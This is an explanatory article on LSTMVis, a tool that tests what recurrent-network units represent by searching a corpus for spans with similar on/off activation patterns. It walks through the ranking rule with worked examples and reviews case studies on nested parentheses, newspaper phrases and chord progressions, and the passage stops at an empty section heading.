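# Searching a text corpus for similar activation patterns to test what a neural network's units represent

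## What are hidden-state patterns, and why search a corpus for them?

Searching a corpus for similar activation patterns is a way to test what the internal parts of a neural network represent. A network that processes text computes a long list of numbers at every word. A researcher may suspect that some of those numbers track a property of the text, such as being inside a noun phrase. To check, the researcher picks a phrase that has the property, notes which numbers are high over it, and searches a large body of text for other phrases over which the same numbers are high. The suspicion gains support if those are noun phrases too, and loses some if all they have in common is the word "the". *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method in this form, along with LSTMVis, an interactive tool that carries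 out the search. A journal version, *LSTMVis*, appeared in 2018.

### From text to activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters, and is usually trained to predict the next one. The network converts each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes it through one or more layers, each of which outputs a new vector. Each coordinate of a layer's output vector is a unit, and its value at a given token is the unit's activation. One model that Strobelt and colleagues examined had 650 units per layer. Over a million tokens, the activations of one such layer fill a table with 650 rows, one for each unit, and a million columns, each holding the state of the whole layer at one token.

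LSTMVis works on recurrent neural networks, which process tokens in order and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each token to the next. With xₜ for the input vector at position t and hₜ for the hidden state there, the rule is:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The function is the same at every position. The simplest version, which Karpathy (2015) writes out in a few lines of code in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, multiplies the previous hidden state by one matrix of learned weights and the new input by another, adds the results, and squashes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The model then computes its probabilities for the next token from the hidden state of the top layer. Anything in the earlier text that affects the prediction must therefore affect that vector. For example, if the model is to predict the closing mark of a quotation that opened two hundred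 characters ago, some coordinate or combination of coordinates must encode that a quotation is open.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a second vector, the cell state cₜ, which makes it easier to hold information over long stretches. Its update has two lines:

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The vectors f, i and o are gates, whose values, between 0 and 1, the network recomputes at each token, and g is proposed new content, with values between −1 and 1. Where f is near 1 and i is near 0, a coordinate of the cell state keeps its old value. In principle, a single coordinate could therefore record an open quotation. At the opening mark, the network raises i and writes a value near 1 to the coordinate. It preserves that value by keeping f near 1 through the quoted words, then erases it by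 dropping f to 0 at the closing mark. Finding out whether training produces such coordinates requires examining trained networks.

The vocabulary in this literature is loose. Strobelt and colleagues use "hidden state" for a single coordinate, including coordinates of the cell state, which they found easier to work with. Other researchers use "neurons" or "cells". For the search, a hidden-state pattern is a record of which units are on and which are off across a stretch of text. A unit is on when its value is at or above a threshold that the researcher sets.

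The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, does not pass such a state from token to token. Its attention layers let each position draw directly on the vectors at other positions, and its feed-forward layers then transform each position's vector separately. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) studies these feed-forward layers. A transformer still produces a vector of activations at every token, so researchers can ask the same questions about it.

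### What it means for a unit to represent something

If a unit represents "inside a noun phrase", it should be on inside noun phrases and off elsewhere in any text, including text nobody has looked at yet, with few exceptions in either direction. If a group of units represents the property together, each unit can be less selective. Suppose one unit is on in noun phrases and in dates, and another is on in noun phrases and in quoted speech. Both are on at once only in noun phrases and quoted dates, so the pair identifies noun phrases much better than either unit does alone.

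A single sentence cannot test a claim about what a unit represents. Suppose a unit is active on all three words of "a little prince" and inactive on the words either side. The unit may track noun phrases, but it may equally track whatever follows the word "a", descriptions of people, the vocabulary of children's stories, or the last few words before a full stop. The phrase fits all of these explanations, so distinguishing them requires other text, such as a noun phrase without "a" or a description of a person that is not a noun phrase.

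Units can also appear to follow a phrase by chance. Suppose each of 650 units were on at a random third of all tokens. Any three-word phrase would then have about 24 units on from beginning to end (650 divided by 27). Real activations tend to persist from one token to the next, which would push the figure higher. A researcher who looks hard at any phrase will therefore nearly always find units that appear to follow it.

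### Inspecting one unit at a time

Before LSTMVis, researchers commonly picked a unit and looked at what it did. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained character-level models on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They then coloured passages by the value of a single LSTM cell. Some cells were easy to interpret. One started high at the beginning of each line and decayed steadily until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

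The quotation cell is the most striking of these because it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that it developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. They also compared the LSTM's predictions with those of a model that sees only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come roughly every 70 characters. This is good evidence that the network tracks line length somewhere, but weaker evidence that the line-length cell is where it does so, since other units could carry the same information.

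The well-known URL example comes from Karpathy's blog post of the same year, which used a model trained on Wikipedia's raw text. One unit turned on inside web addresses and off outside them. Another turned on inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but only after the second opening bracket. Karpathy inferred that a different unit must track whether one bracket or two have appeared, which suggests that the mechanism is spread over more than one unit. He acknowledges that he picked units that looked interesting from many that did not, estimates that about 5% are readable, and calls a lot of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed.

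A more systematic approach is to select passages from the corpus by how strongly they activate each unit. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, adapted this idea from research on image networks and called it "top K contexts". They ran every sentence of a corpus through the network, recorded every unit's activation at every token, and sorted the tokens for each unit from highest activation to lowest. The tokens at the top of each list, with a few words of context, show what activates the unit most strongly. Their network read image captions through two pathways, one predicting features of the picture and the other predicting the next word.

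Some of the lists were easy to name. For one unit in the picture pathway, the top 20 three-word contexts were all about home electronics. Other lists mixed grammar with subject matter. A unit in the next-word pathway responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of travel, as in "other cars driving". Another responded to a preposition, an article and a noun related to the outdoors in all of its top 20 contexts. It had at first looked like a preposition detector, and a reader who saw only one or two of those captions would probably have mislabeled it.

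Researchers still rank inputs by a single unit's activation. Vijayakumar reviews work in which researchers retrieved the inputs that most strongly activated individual units in a transformer's feed-forward layers and asked people to describe the patterns. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, choose units partly by their top-activating passages. The method assumes that high activation indicates importance, as Kádár and colleagues state explicitly, and it doesn't show what the unit does at moderate values. It also assumes that one unit is the right thing to look at.

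For LSTMs trained on ordinary text, that last assumption often fails. Strobelt and colleagues found that single units in their text models were rarely interpretable, and the exceptions they list involve quotes, brackets and commas. Karpathy's examples track similar properties. These properties are unusual in having a visible mark in the text that can switch a unit on or off, which noun phrases lack. A blog summary of another visualisation tool, *Understanding hidden memories of recurrent neural networks* (2019), describes a many-to-many relation in which each input word generally changes nearly all the units, and one unit may respond strongly to many words. Cleaner cases occur in artificial languages. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports that in a small LSTM trained on strings that interleave six kinds of brackets, six of the eight units behaved like separate counters.

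Researchers now dispute whether the same pessimism should extend to transformers. For years, those studying transformers moved from single units to learned substitutes such as the features of sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several researchers argued that this move was at least partly unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward units describe a model's computation as sparsely as those learned features do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes the working hypothesis that most units in current models are understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a unit and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.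 These results don't overturn what Strobelt and colleagues saw, because an LSTM's cell state is a different kind of unit, but they do mean that the finding that single units are unreadable is specific to particular networks and methods of examining them.

### Starting from a phrase

The inspection methods above all start with a unit and look for text that activates it. LSTMVis, by Strobelt and colleagues, starts with a phrase the researcher selects. It finds every unit that stays on throughout the phrase, then searches for other phrases that activate the same units, ranking them by how many of those units they share. Strobelt and colleagues call these two steps "select" and "match". Because the phrase determines which units are used, the researcher doesn't have to guess in advance which of several hundred matter.

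In an early prototype, the researcher selected units by marking ranges of activation on the plot, one token at a time. This was laborious for longer phrases, and Strobelt and colleagues felt that it also separated the selection from the words that had prompted it. Using a threshold to reduce each activation to on or off let them move the selection onto the text. The drawback is that a unit just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it.

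LSTMVis was designed with three goals. A researcher should be able to form a hypothesis about what the units capture by reading the text closely and looking at how the activations change. Matching should then help the researcher refine the hypothesis, which may mean rejecting it. The tool should also support comparison between models and between datasets, to show whether a pattern found in one network appears in another. To allow such comparisons, LSTMVis needs only a vector at every token, so it works with any layer of any model that provides one. It can also display annotations, such as part-of-speech labels, next to the matches so that the researcher doesn't have to judge their similarity by eye alone.

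Strobelt and colleagues illustrate the selection step with the phrase "a little prince". With the threshold at 0.3, the selection contains every unit whose activation is at least 0.3 at all three words. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves fewer units. Some of these were already on at the preceding word, "of", so they cannot be marking the start of this phrase in particular. The researcher can remove them by requiring units to be off at "of", and can add the same requirement at the full stop after the phrase. The remaining units come on with "a" and go off after "prince".

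If the search returned "the old house", "his second letter" and "three ships", for example, that would favour the noun-phrase reading, because these phrases share no words with the query and have nothing to do with royalty or childhood. A list of "a little girl", "a little later" and "a little too much" would instead point to the words "a little", because the last two are not noun phrases of the same kind. If the list contained both kinds of match, the most likely explanation would be that some units in the group respond to the grammar and others to the wording. The researcher could then deselect units one by one and run the search again.

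## How does the search find and rank matching spans?

Strobelt and colleagues define a match as a span that would give a similar set of units if the researcher selected it instead, with the same settings. The search covers a reference corpus, which is a stored text and the network's activations on it.

### From a phrase to a set of units

The researcher marks a query span, which can be any unbroken run of tokens, and sets a threshold, written ℓ. The query set, S1, contains every unit whose activation is at or above ℓ at every token of the span. With h(t, c) for the activation of unit c at token t, and a query span running from token p to token q:

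S1 = {c : h(t, c) ≥ ℓ for all t from p to q}

A unit is excluded from S1 if it drops below ℓ at even one token inside the phrase, which happens more often in longer phrases. For example, if a unit tracks noun phrases and is above ℓ at 95% of the tokens inside them, independently from one token to the next, it will stay above ℓ throughout 86% of three-word noun phrases but only 60% of ten-word ones.

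The researcher can add two boundary conditions by extending a slider past either end of the phrase. With "off before", a unit enters S1 only if its activation is below ℓ at the token just before the span. "Off after" applies the same test to the token just after it.

Some invented activations for "a little prince" show which units each setting removes.

| Unit | of | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
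| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.3, S1 is {A, B, C, D, F}. Unit E is excluded because its value at "little" is too low. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes D, which was only weakly on. Requiring units to be off at "of" removes B, and requiring them to be off at the full stop removes C, leaving S1 as {A, F}.

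Raising the threshold can add units as well as remove them when the search uses boundary conditions, because a unit then counts as off more easily at the neighbouring tokens. Without those conditions, it can only remove units. For example, unit F has a value of 0.4 at the neighbouring token "of", so with both boundary conditions it fails at a threshold of 0.3 and passes at 0.6. Unit D passes at 0.3 and fails at 0.6, so the selection changes from {A, D} to {A, F}. Two searches on the same phrase can therefore use partly different units even when they select the same number.

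LSTMVis applies one threshold to all units, although units differ in their usual range. At a threshold of 0.3, a unit that hovers around 0.5 throughout the corpus is on nearly everywhere, and one that never exceeds 0.25 is never on. A common alternative, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) formalizes, is to give each unit its own cut-off so that a fixed fraction of its activations, such as the top 5%, count as on. All units are then on equally often, and each is on only when its activation is high relative to its usual range. But no single fraction suits every property. Noun phrases cover far more than 5% of ordinary English text, so under a top-5% rule even a unit that tracked noun phrases perfectly would be off at most noun-phrase tokens.

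### From a candidate span to a rank

LSTMVis applies the same test to spans elsewhere in the corpus. For a candidate span running from token a to token b, the candidate set is:

S2 = {c : h(t, c) ≥ ℓ for all t from a to b}

The threshold is the one the researcher chose for the query. If the query has an "off before" condition, S2 keeps only units that are also below ℓ at token a − 1. An "off after" condition applies the same test at token b + 1.

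The ranking then uses three quantities in strict order:

1. Candidates with a larger overlap, |S1 ∩ S2|, come first.
2. Among candidates with equal overlap, those with a smaller union, |S1 ∪ S2|, come first. Since S1 is the same for every candidate, the union equals the size of S1 plus the number of extra units, meaning units in S2 that are not in S1. The candidate with the fewest extra units therefore wins the tie.
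3. If candidates are still tied, their length, b − a, decides. Strobelt and colleagues give the union a minus sign and the length none, so the longer span wins.

The interface displays the top 50.

A small example shows the rule at work. Let S1 be {1, 3, 5}, and suppose the corpus contains the words "saw the old king" followed by a full stop, with these units on at each token:

| saw | the | old | king | . |
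|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | {1, 3, 5, 7} | {1, 3, 5, 7, 8} | {1, 3, 5, 8} | {2, 5} |

Five tokens contain 15 spans. To find S2 for any of them, take the units that appear at all of its tokens. The six spans drawn from "the old king" score as follows:

| Span | S2 | Overlap | Extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | {1, 3, 5, 7} | 3 | 1 |
| old | {1, 3, 5, 7, 8} | 3 | 2 |
| king | {1, 3, 5, 8} | 3 | 1 |
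| the old | {1, 3, 5, 7} | 3 | 1 |
| old king | {1, 3, 5, 8} | 3 | 1 |
| the old king | {1, 3, 5} | 3 | 0 |

The other nine spans include "saw" or the full stop. Any span that includes "saw" has an overlap of 0, because none of the three query units is on there, and any that includes the full stop has an overlap of at most 1. The six spans in the table all have the maximum overlap of 3, so they are ranked by the second criterion, the number of extra units. "The old king" ranks first with no extra units, because unit 7 is off at "king" and unit 8 is off at "the".

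In any text, adding a token to a span adds a condition that every unit in S2 must meet, so S2 can lose units but never gain any. The overlap can't rise either, so a single word always has at least as much overlap as any phrase containing it, and ranking by overlap alone would never put the phrase above the word. The tie-break on extra units partly corrects for this, since a longer span loses units that respond to particular words, but it only applies to candidates with equal overlap. If unit 5 had been off at "king", "the old king" would have had an overlap of 2 and ranked below both "the" and "old".

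Length matters when extending a span cannot remove any more extra units. Suppose units 7 and 8 had been off at "old". Then "old", "the old", "old king" and "the old king" would all have had S2 = {1, 3, 5}, with full overlap and no extra units, and the third criterion, length, would have picked "the old king".

Boundary conditions affect the ranking much more strongly. Suppose the query that produced S1 also required its units to be off before the span. The token before the candidate "old king" is "the", where units 1, 3 and 5 are already on. These units are removed from S2, which shrinks from {1, 3, 5, 8} to {8}, and the overlap falls from 3 to 0. The overlaps for "old" and "king" also fall to 0. "The", "the old" and "the old king" keep their overlap of 3 because none of the query units is on at the preceding token, "saw".

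Requiring units to be off after the span as well removes the remaining fragments. The query units are still on at the word after "the" and at the word after "the old", so the overlap for both spans drops to 0. The overlap for "the old king" falls to 2, because unit 5 is still on at the full stop, but no other span in the sentence now scores more than 1. With this condition, a longer span can therefore have more overlap than a shorter one that starts at the same word. A researcher looking for whole phrases has good reason to use both conditions, because without them the fragments of one good match can fill several of the 50 places.

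### Overlap compared with Jaccard similarity

Jaccard similarity is a standard measure of how alike two sets are. It divides the size of their intersection by the size of their union, which are the first two quantities in the LSTMVis ranking. If a candidate shares k units with S1 and has e extra units, its Jaccard similarity is:

k / (|S1| + e)

LSTMVis and Jaccard rank candidates with equal overlap in the same order, because both place candidates with more extra units lower. They can disagree when one candidate has both more overlap and more extra units. LSTMVis uses extra units only to break ties, so it always ranks the candidate with more overlap higher, while under Jaccard enough extra units can outweigh the larger overlap.

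Suppose S1 has four units. One candidate shares three of them and has 20 extra units, while another shares two and has no extra units. LSTMVis ranks the first candidate higher because it shares more units with S1. Jaccard similarity ranks the second higher, since the first scores 3/24, or 0.125, and the second scores 2/4, or 0.5. If the first candidate had only two extra units, the two would tie at 0.5, and with three or more the second would rank higher.

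Database researchers have faced the same choice. In *LSH Ensemble*, Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues (2016) wanted to find columns in other tables that contain as many of a given column's values as possible. They rejected Jaccard because it favours small sets, and used containment, the share of the query's values that the other set includes. Their example query is {Ontario, Toronto}. A column of three provinces includes only Ontario, while a column of twelve places includes both. The longer column ranks higher by containment (1.0 against 0.5) but lower by Jaccard (2/12 against 1/4). (The paper prints 2/12 as 0.083 instead of 0.167, but the order is the same.) Since the size of the query set S1 is fixed during a search, ranking by overlap gives the same order as ranking by containment.

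Overlap suits a query set that represents just one of the properties a phrase may have. For example, a noun phrase inside a quotation may switch on the noun-phrase units and also many units that track the quotation. A search for noun phrases should still find it, but Jaccard would rank it lower because the quotation units are on. However, overlap favors spans that switch on a large part of the layer. These spans share units with almost any query, so LSTMVis will rank them highly even if the match is due to chance.

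The two measures also tend to return spans of different lengths. If 650 units were each on at a random third of tokens, about 217 would be on at a single token, but only about 24 would stay on through three tokens. If S1 is small, nearly all of the 217 are outside it, so Jaccard gives single tokens very low scores. Overlap favours single tokens because their units have had no chance to turn off. LSTMVis partly remedies this with a histogram of match lengths, where the researcher can click a bar to see only the matches of that length.

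Jaccard is symmetrical, so it makes more sense when neither set is the query. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses it to measure whether inputs from the same group activate similar sets of units. It averages the similarity over 8,192 random pairs of inputs from the same group, does the same for pairs from different groups, and subtracts the second average from the first. Neither input in these pairs is a query, whereas in LSTMVis the researcher has selected S1 and wants to know how many of its units are active elsewhere.

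### Searching a million tokens

A corpus of T tokens contains T(T + 1)/2 spans, or about 500 billion for a million tokens. Limiting spans to 20 tokens still leaves nearly 20 million, each of which would need its own S2. LSTMVis therefore scores only spans over which some minimum number of units from S1 stay on.

The filter does not change the top 50 as long as at least 50 spans pass it. Overlap is the first ranking criterion, so a span below the minimum can never rank above one that reaches it. Under Jaccard ranking, the same filter could remove spans that belong in the top 50. In the four-unit example, a minimum overlap of three would remove the candidate that scores 0.5 and keep the one that scores 0.125.

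Strobelt and colleagues find the qualifying spans with run-length encoding, which stores a sequence as runs of repeated values. In the example sentence, units 1 and 3 are each off for one token, on for three and off for one. Unit 5 is off for one and on for four. A unit stays on throughout a span exactly when one of its "on" runs covers the whole span, so the search can compare the ends of the span with the ends of the run instead of checking every token.

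The runs also make it easy to count how many query units are on at each token. One way is to move through the text, adding one when a run begins for a unit in S1 and subtracting one after it ends. For the example sentence, the counts are 0, 3, 3, 3 and 1. If the minimum overlap is two, no qualifying span can include "saw" or the full stop, which leaves 6 of the 15 spans. The search still has to check that the same units are on throughout each remaining span, because the counts don't show which units are on. If units 1 and 3 were on at one token and units 3 and 5 at the next, the count would be two at each token, but only unit 3 would be on at both.

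The filtering step saves work by reading only the activations of units in S1, perhaps a dozen out of 650. The search uses the rest of the layer only to count extra units in spans that pass the filter. The encoding is also compact if units tend to stay on or off for many tokens at a time. It saves nothing for a unit that switches at every other word, because that unit produces a run for almost every token. Changing the threshold also changes the runs.

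### What the tool reads

The search uses activations that the researcher recorded beforehand, so it does not run the network. According to its documentation, LSTMVis needs three files. The first contains the activation vector at each position in the text, the second contains a number identifying the word at each position, and the third is a dictionary that maps those numbers to words. A short configuration file lists the three files and specifies which layers can be searched.

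Activation files are large. At four bytes per number, the activations of a 650-unit layer over a million tokens take up 2.6 gigabytes. One example dataset supplied with the tool, made from children's books, is 2.2 gigabytes.

LSTMVis' *tensorflow statereader*, a small example program, shows how to make the recording. It trains an LSTM, by default with two layers of 200 units, and saves the cell state after every token in the format that the search needs. Changing one index in the code saves the hidden state instead. This choice affects which coordinates count as on at a given threshold, because the output gate scales down the hidden state. For example, a coordinate with a cell value of 2.0 and an output gate of 0.2 has a hidden value of only about 0.19. At a threshold of 0.3, it would be on in a search of cell states but off in a search of hidden states, although the network holds the same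 information. This may be partly why Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with.

A researcher can optionally annotate every token with a category, such as its part of speech, or a number on any scale, and LSTMVis displays these annotations as coloured bands alongside the matches. The ranking doesn't use them, so if the top matches turn out to be noun phrases, that isn't because the search used noun-phrase labels.

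### What the rule leaves out

A query can specify only that units stay on throughout a span and, optionally, that they are off just before or just after it. It cannot specify units that come on halfway through a phrase, or one unit that switches off as another switches on. It also cannot require a unit to be off inside the span, so if a network marked noun phrases by turning a unit off, S1 would not include that unit.

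Negative activations cause a related problem. Units in an LSTM can take negative values, and any positive threshold counts a unit at −0.9 as off, just like one at 0. But the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so −0.9 contributes as much as 0.9, in the opposite direction. A unit that goes strongly negative in every noun phrase would be an excellent noun-phrase detector, but the search would miss it.

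LSTMVis comes with a tool that works around this. It replaces each unit with two, one for the positive part of its activation and one for the size of the negative part:

positive part = max(h, 0)

negative part = max(−h, 0)

A unit at −0.9 becomes a pair with values 0 and 0.9, and the second is on at a threshold of 0.3. This doubles the number of units and the disk space needed. Researchers sometimes make the same split when describing units in language models. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), for instance, has a language model write separate descriptions of what makes a unit's activation positive and what makes it negative.

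There is direct evidence that negative values matter for grammar in transformers. A unit in a feed-forward layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and passes it through a fixed function. In older designs, that function set every negative value to zero, but newer designs often use smooth functions that let some of the negative signal through. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, studied three language models of the newer kind (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B). In each layer, they chose the 1% of units whose pre-activations departed furthest from a bell curve and set those units' negative pre-activations to zero, leaving the positive ones unchanged.

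All three models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To check that this was more than general damage, Kong and colleagues applied the same treatment to the units with the most bell-shaped distributions, adding units until the models' overall ability to predict text had fallen by the same amount. This took between 20% and 50% of the units in each layer, depending on the model, and left grammatical performance largely intact. But on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, Llama's error rates rose by only about 4 percentage points on average when the researchers altered the 1% of units, compared with about 11 in the comparison condition. Llama's text predictions worsened mainly for determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles. Determiners often open noun phrases, so a search for noun-phrase units that ignored negative values could miss some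 of the most relevant evidence.

Splitting the units helps only if the recording preserves the negative values. The smooth function in these three models, SiLU, never outputs a value below about −0.28. If a researcher recorded its output and split each unit in two, the negative part would never reach a threshold of 0.3. The researcher would have to record the pre-activations or choose a much lower threshold for the negative parts.

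The on/off rule also discards how far a unit exceeds the threshold. This does little harm if a higher activation just means more of the same property. It does more if different levels mean different things. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues that they often do, and links each concept to a range of a unit's activations instead of to the unit as a whole. For each concept, it takes the unit's mean activation μ on examples of that concept and the standard deviation σ, and defines the range as:

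[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

The researcher chooses τ, which sets the width of the range. Suppose a unit averages 0.4 in dates, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.8 in noun phrases, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With τ = 2, the range is 0.3 to 0.5 for dates and 0.6 to 1.0 for noun phrases. A threshold of 0.6 separates the noun phrases from the dates, but no threshold can pick out the dates alone, because any threshold low enough to include them also includes the noun phrases. A researcher who selected a date at a threshold of 0.3 would match both kinds of phrase, and might conclude that the unit does not distinguish between them.

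## What did matching reveal in the first models it was tried on?

Strobelt and colleagues tried LSTMVis on many kinds of network, including translation systems, summarisers and classifiers. Their 2016 paper describes three cases in detail: an artificial language of nested parentheses, newspaper text, and chord sequences from popular songs. They picked these cases to demonstrate how widely the method applies, so they illustrate what a successful search can find but give little evidence of how often searches succeed.

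### Nested parentheses

The artificial language has seven symbols: an opening and a closing parenthesis and the digits 0 to 4. An opening parenthesis raises the nesting level by one, a closing one lowers it, and the level never goes above four. Digits appear at random, but each must equal the level at its position, as in this string:

( 1 ( ( 3 ( 4 4 ) 3 ) ) ) 0

Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol. A network can only do this well if it tracks the level. At level four, for instance, only "4" or a closing parenthesis can come next. The researchers therefore had a good idea in advance of what the units should represent, which made the language a useful check on the tool.

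A plot of the cell states showed that most changes happened at parentheses. The researchers then selected "( 4", the start of a stretch at level four. Several units stayed on over it, and in the surrounding text the same units were on over other level-four stretches of different lengths, including "( 4 4 4" and an empty pair of parentheses.

The empty pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network reads from left to right and its state at an opening parenthesis cannot depend on whether a digit or a closing parenthesis follows. It matters more that the units are off at other levels. A unit that switched on at every opening parenthesis and at every "4" would also stay on over "( 4", and only its behaviour at shallower parentheses would distinguish it from a unit that represents the fourth level. Strobelt and colleagues judged from the plot that several units represented the fourth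 level. They could have measured this exactly by computing the level at every symbol and counting how often a unit is on at level four and off elsewhere.

They present the result as confirmation of earlier findings that recurrent networks can learn simple nested languages. The result does not show that the network can count in general, because with a maximum depth of four, the network only has to distinguish five levels and could use separate units for each.

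### Noun phrases and verb phrases

Newspaper text is a harder case, because nobody knows beforehand which properties a network trained on it will represent. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 units on the Penn Treebank, a corpus that linguists have annotated with grammatical structure. The network learned to predict the next word and never saw the annotations. For part of the corpus, the researchers displayed labels that divide each sentence into short phrases, such as noun, verb and prepositional phrases.

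One query was "a very marked improvement", with the condition that the units turn off when the network reads "improvement". The matches were all noun phrases, and they began with different words, so the units were not simply responding to "a". But because of the turn-off condition, the query selects units that are on while the phrase still lacks its noun and off when the noun arrives. Whether the noun is still to come is useful information for predicting the next word. "Inside a noun phrase that has not reached its noun" may therefore describe these units better than "inside a noun phrase".

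The other query, "has invited", had no condition at its right-hand end, and it returned a variety of unfinished verb phrases. In their wider experiments, Strobelt and colleagues found that noun phrases led to "almost entirely" noun-phrase matches and the beginnings of verb phrases to "primarily" verb-phrase matches. They give no counts, which would help in judging the two results. According to *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task*, which describes the labels, 51% of the labelled phrases in this part of the treebank are noun phrases and only 20% are verb phrases, so a list made up mostly of verb phrases is more surprising.

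Strobelt and colleagues write that the matches hint at a representation that distinguishes the two types of phrase, but that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis". Its purpose is to supply clues for further analysis, and they carried out one such analysis outside the tool.

### A check on every labelled phrase

For each labelled phrase of more than one word, Strobelt and colleagues computed the set S1, as LSTMVis would if a researcher had selected that phrase. Each set can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per unit. The researchers then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most, to these lists. They plotted every phrase along the leading directions, so phrases with similar on/off patterns tend to lie close together. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell largely into separate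 regions of the plot.

This is much stronger evidence than the two example queries. Someone using an interactive tool can try many phrases and remember the ones that gave tidy results, whereas the PCA included every multi-word phrase in the labelled text. PCA also doesn't use the labels. It finds the largest differences between the patterns, which could have reflected the topic of the article or the position of the phrase in its sentence. They line up with the grammar instead, so the difference between noun and verb phrases accounts for a good deal of the variation in which units stay on.

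The map still leaves several explanations open. Noun phrases often start with "the" or "a", and verb phrases with words like "has", "will" or "to", so a network whose units responded only to individual words could produce a similar separation. Running the same analysis on the words alone would show how much of the separation comes from vocabulary. Phrase length could also contribute, since S1 can only shrink as a phrase gets longer, and the two types may differ in typical length.

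The analysis also uses the annotators' phrase boundaries, so it compares noun phrases with verb phrases but not with arbitrary stretches of text such as "improvement in the", which a search of the whole corpus has to reject. It leaves out single-word phrases, which are common. The labelled text has about 212,000 tokens and 107,000 phrases, or fewer than two tokens per phrase.

Even a perfect separation would not show whether the network uses the distinction when it makes predictions. Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021) make this criticism of LSTMVis in general in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*. They say it displays patterns in the hidden state and relates them to particular inputs, but does not connect them to the model's output. Their tool, for networks that classify text, records the prediction the network would make if the text ended at each word. In one film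 review, the prediction starts positive and turns negative as the network processes more of the text.

### Single units in music and text

For the third case, Strobelt and colleagues collected 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and trained an LSTM to predict each chord from the ones before it. In this model, they could often interpret individual units. Some units turned on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when its length varied.

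They illustrate this with three chord progressions, each tracked by a single unit. The Roman numerals give each chord's position in the scale, with lower case for minor chords. The first is I–V–vi–IV, in several orders, which they call the "Don't Stop Believing" progression. The second is I–vi–IV–V, common in songs of the 1950s, and the third is I–V–vi–iii–IV–I, the opening of Pachelbel's Canon.

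The variation in length makes it less likely that these units follow the progressions by chance. Matches in different keys would be stronger evidence. The researchers left the chords in their raw form, so I–V–vi–IV appears as C, G, A minor, F in C major and as G, D, E minor, C in G major. A unit that was active throughout the progression in both keys would be tracking the progression, while one that responded in only one key might be tracking the particular chords. Several matches from the same song would add little evidence, because popular songs repeat the same few chords.

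In text, by contrast, single units were rarely interpretable unless they tracked punctuation. Strobelt and colleagues suggest that single units are more meaningful when the data has more regular long-term structure. A chord progression may also account for much of the information a network needs about its position in a song, whereas in a sentence the network must track grammar, topic and wording at once.

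*Understanding hidden memories of recurrent neural networks* offers a different display for the same problem. It measures how much each word changes each unit on average, then groups units with the words that affect them most. It argues that drawing a line for every unit, as LSTMVis does, becomes impractical with hundreds or thousands of units.

A later experiment found exceptions to this pattern. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied another LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They tested whether it could choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun comes between the plural subject and its verb. They then fixed one unit at a time to zero and repeated the test.

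Two units mattered most when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Removing the first reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, close to guessing, when the subject was plural. Removing the second reduced it from 87% to 54% when the subject was singular. In easier sentences, where the subject and verb were next to each other, removing any single unit made little difference because other units also carried the number of the most recent noun.

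An ordinary LSTMVis search would probably have missed both of these units. Lakretz and colleagues found that each stores its grammatical number as a negative value in the cell state, and the search misses negative values unless the researcher first splits the units into positive and negative parts. Single units may therefore seem hard to interpret partly because of how researchers looked at them. What Arora and colleagues found in the feed-forward units of transformers also fits this possibility.

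### What other people did with the tool

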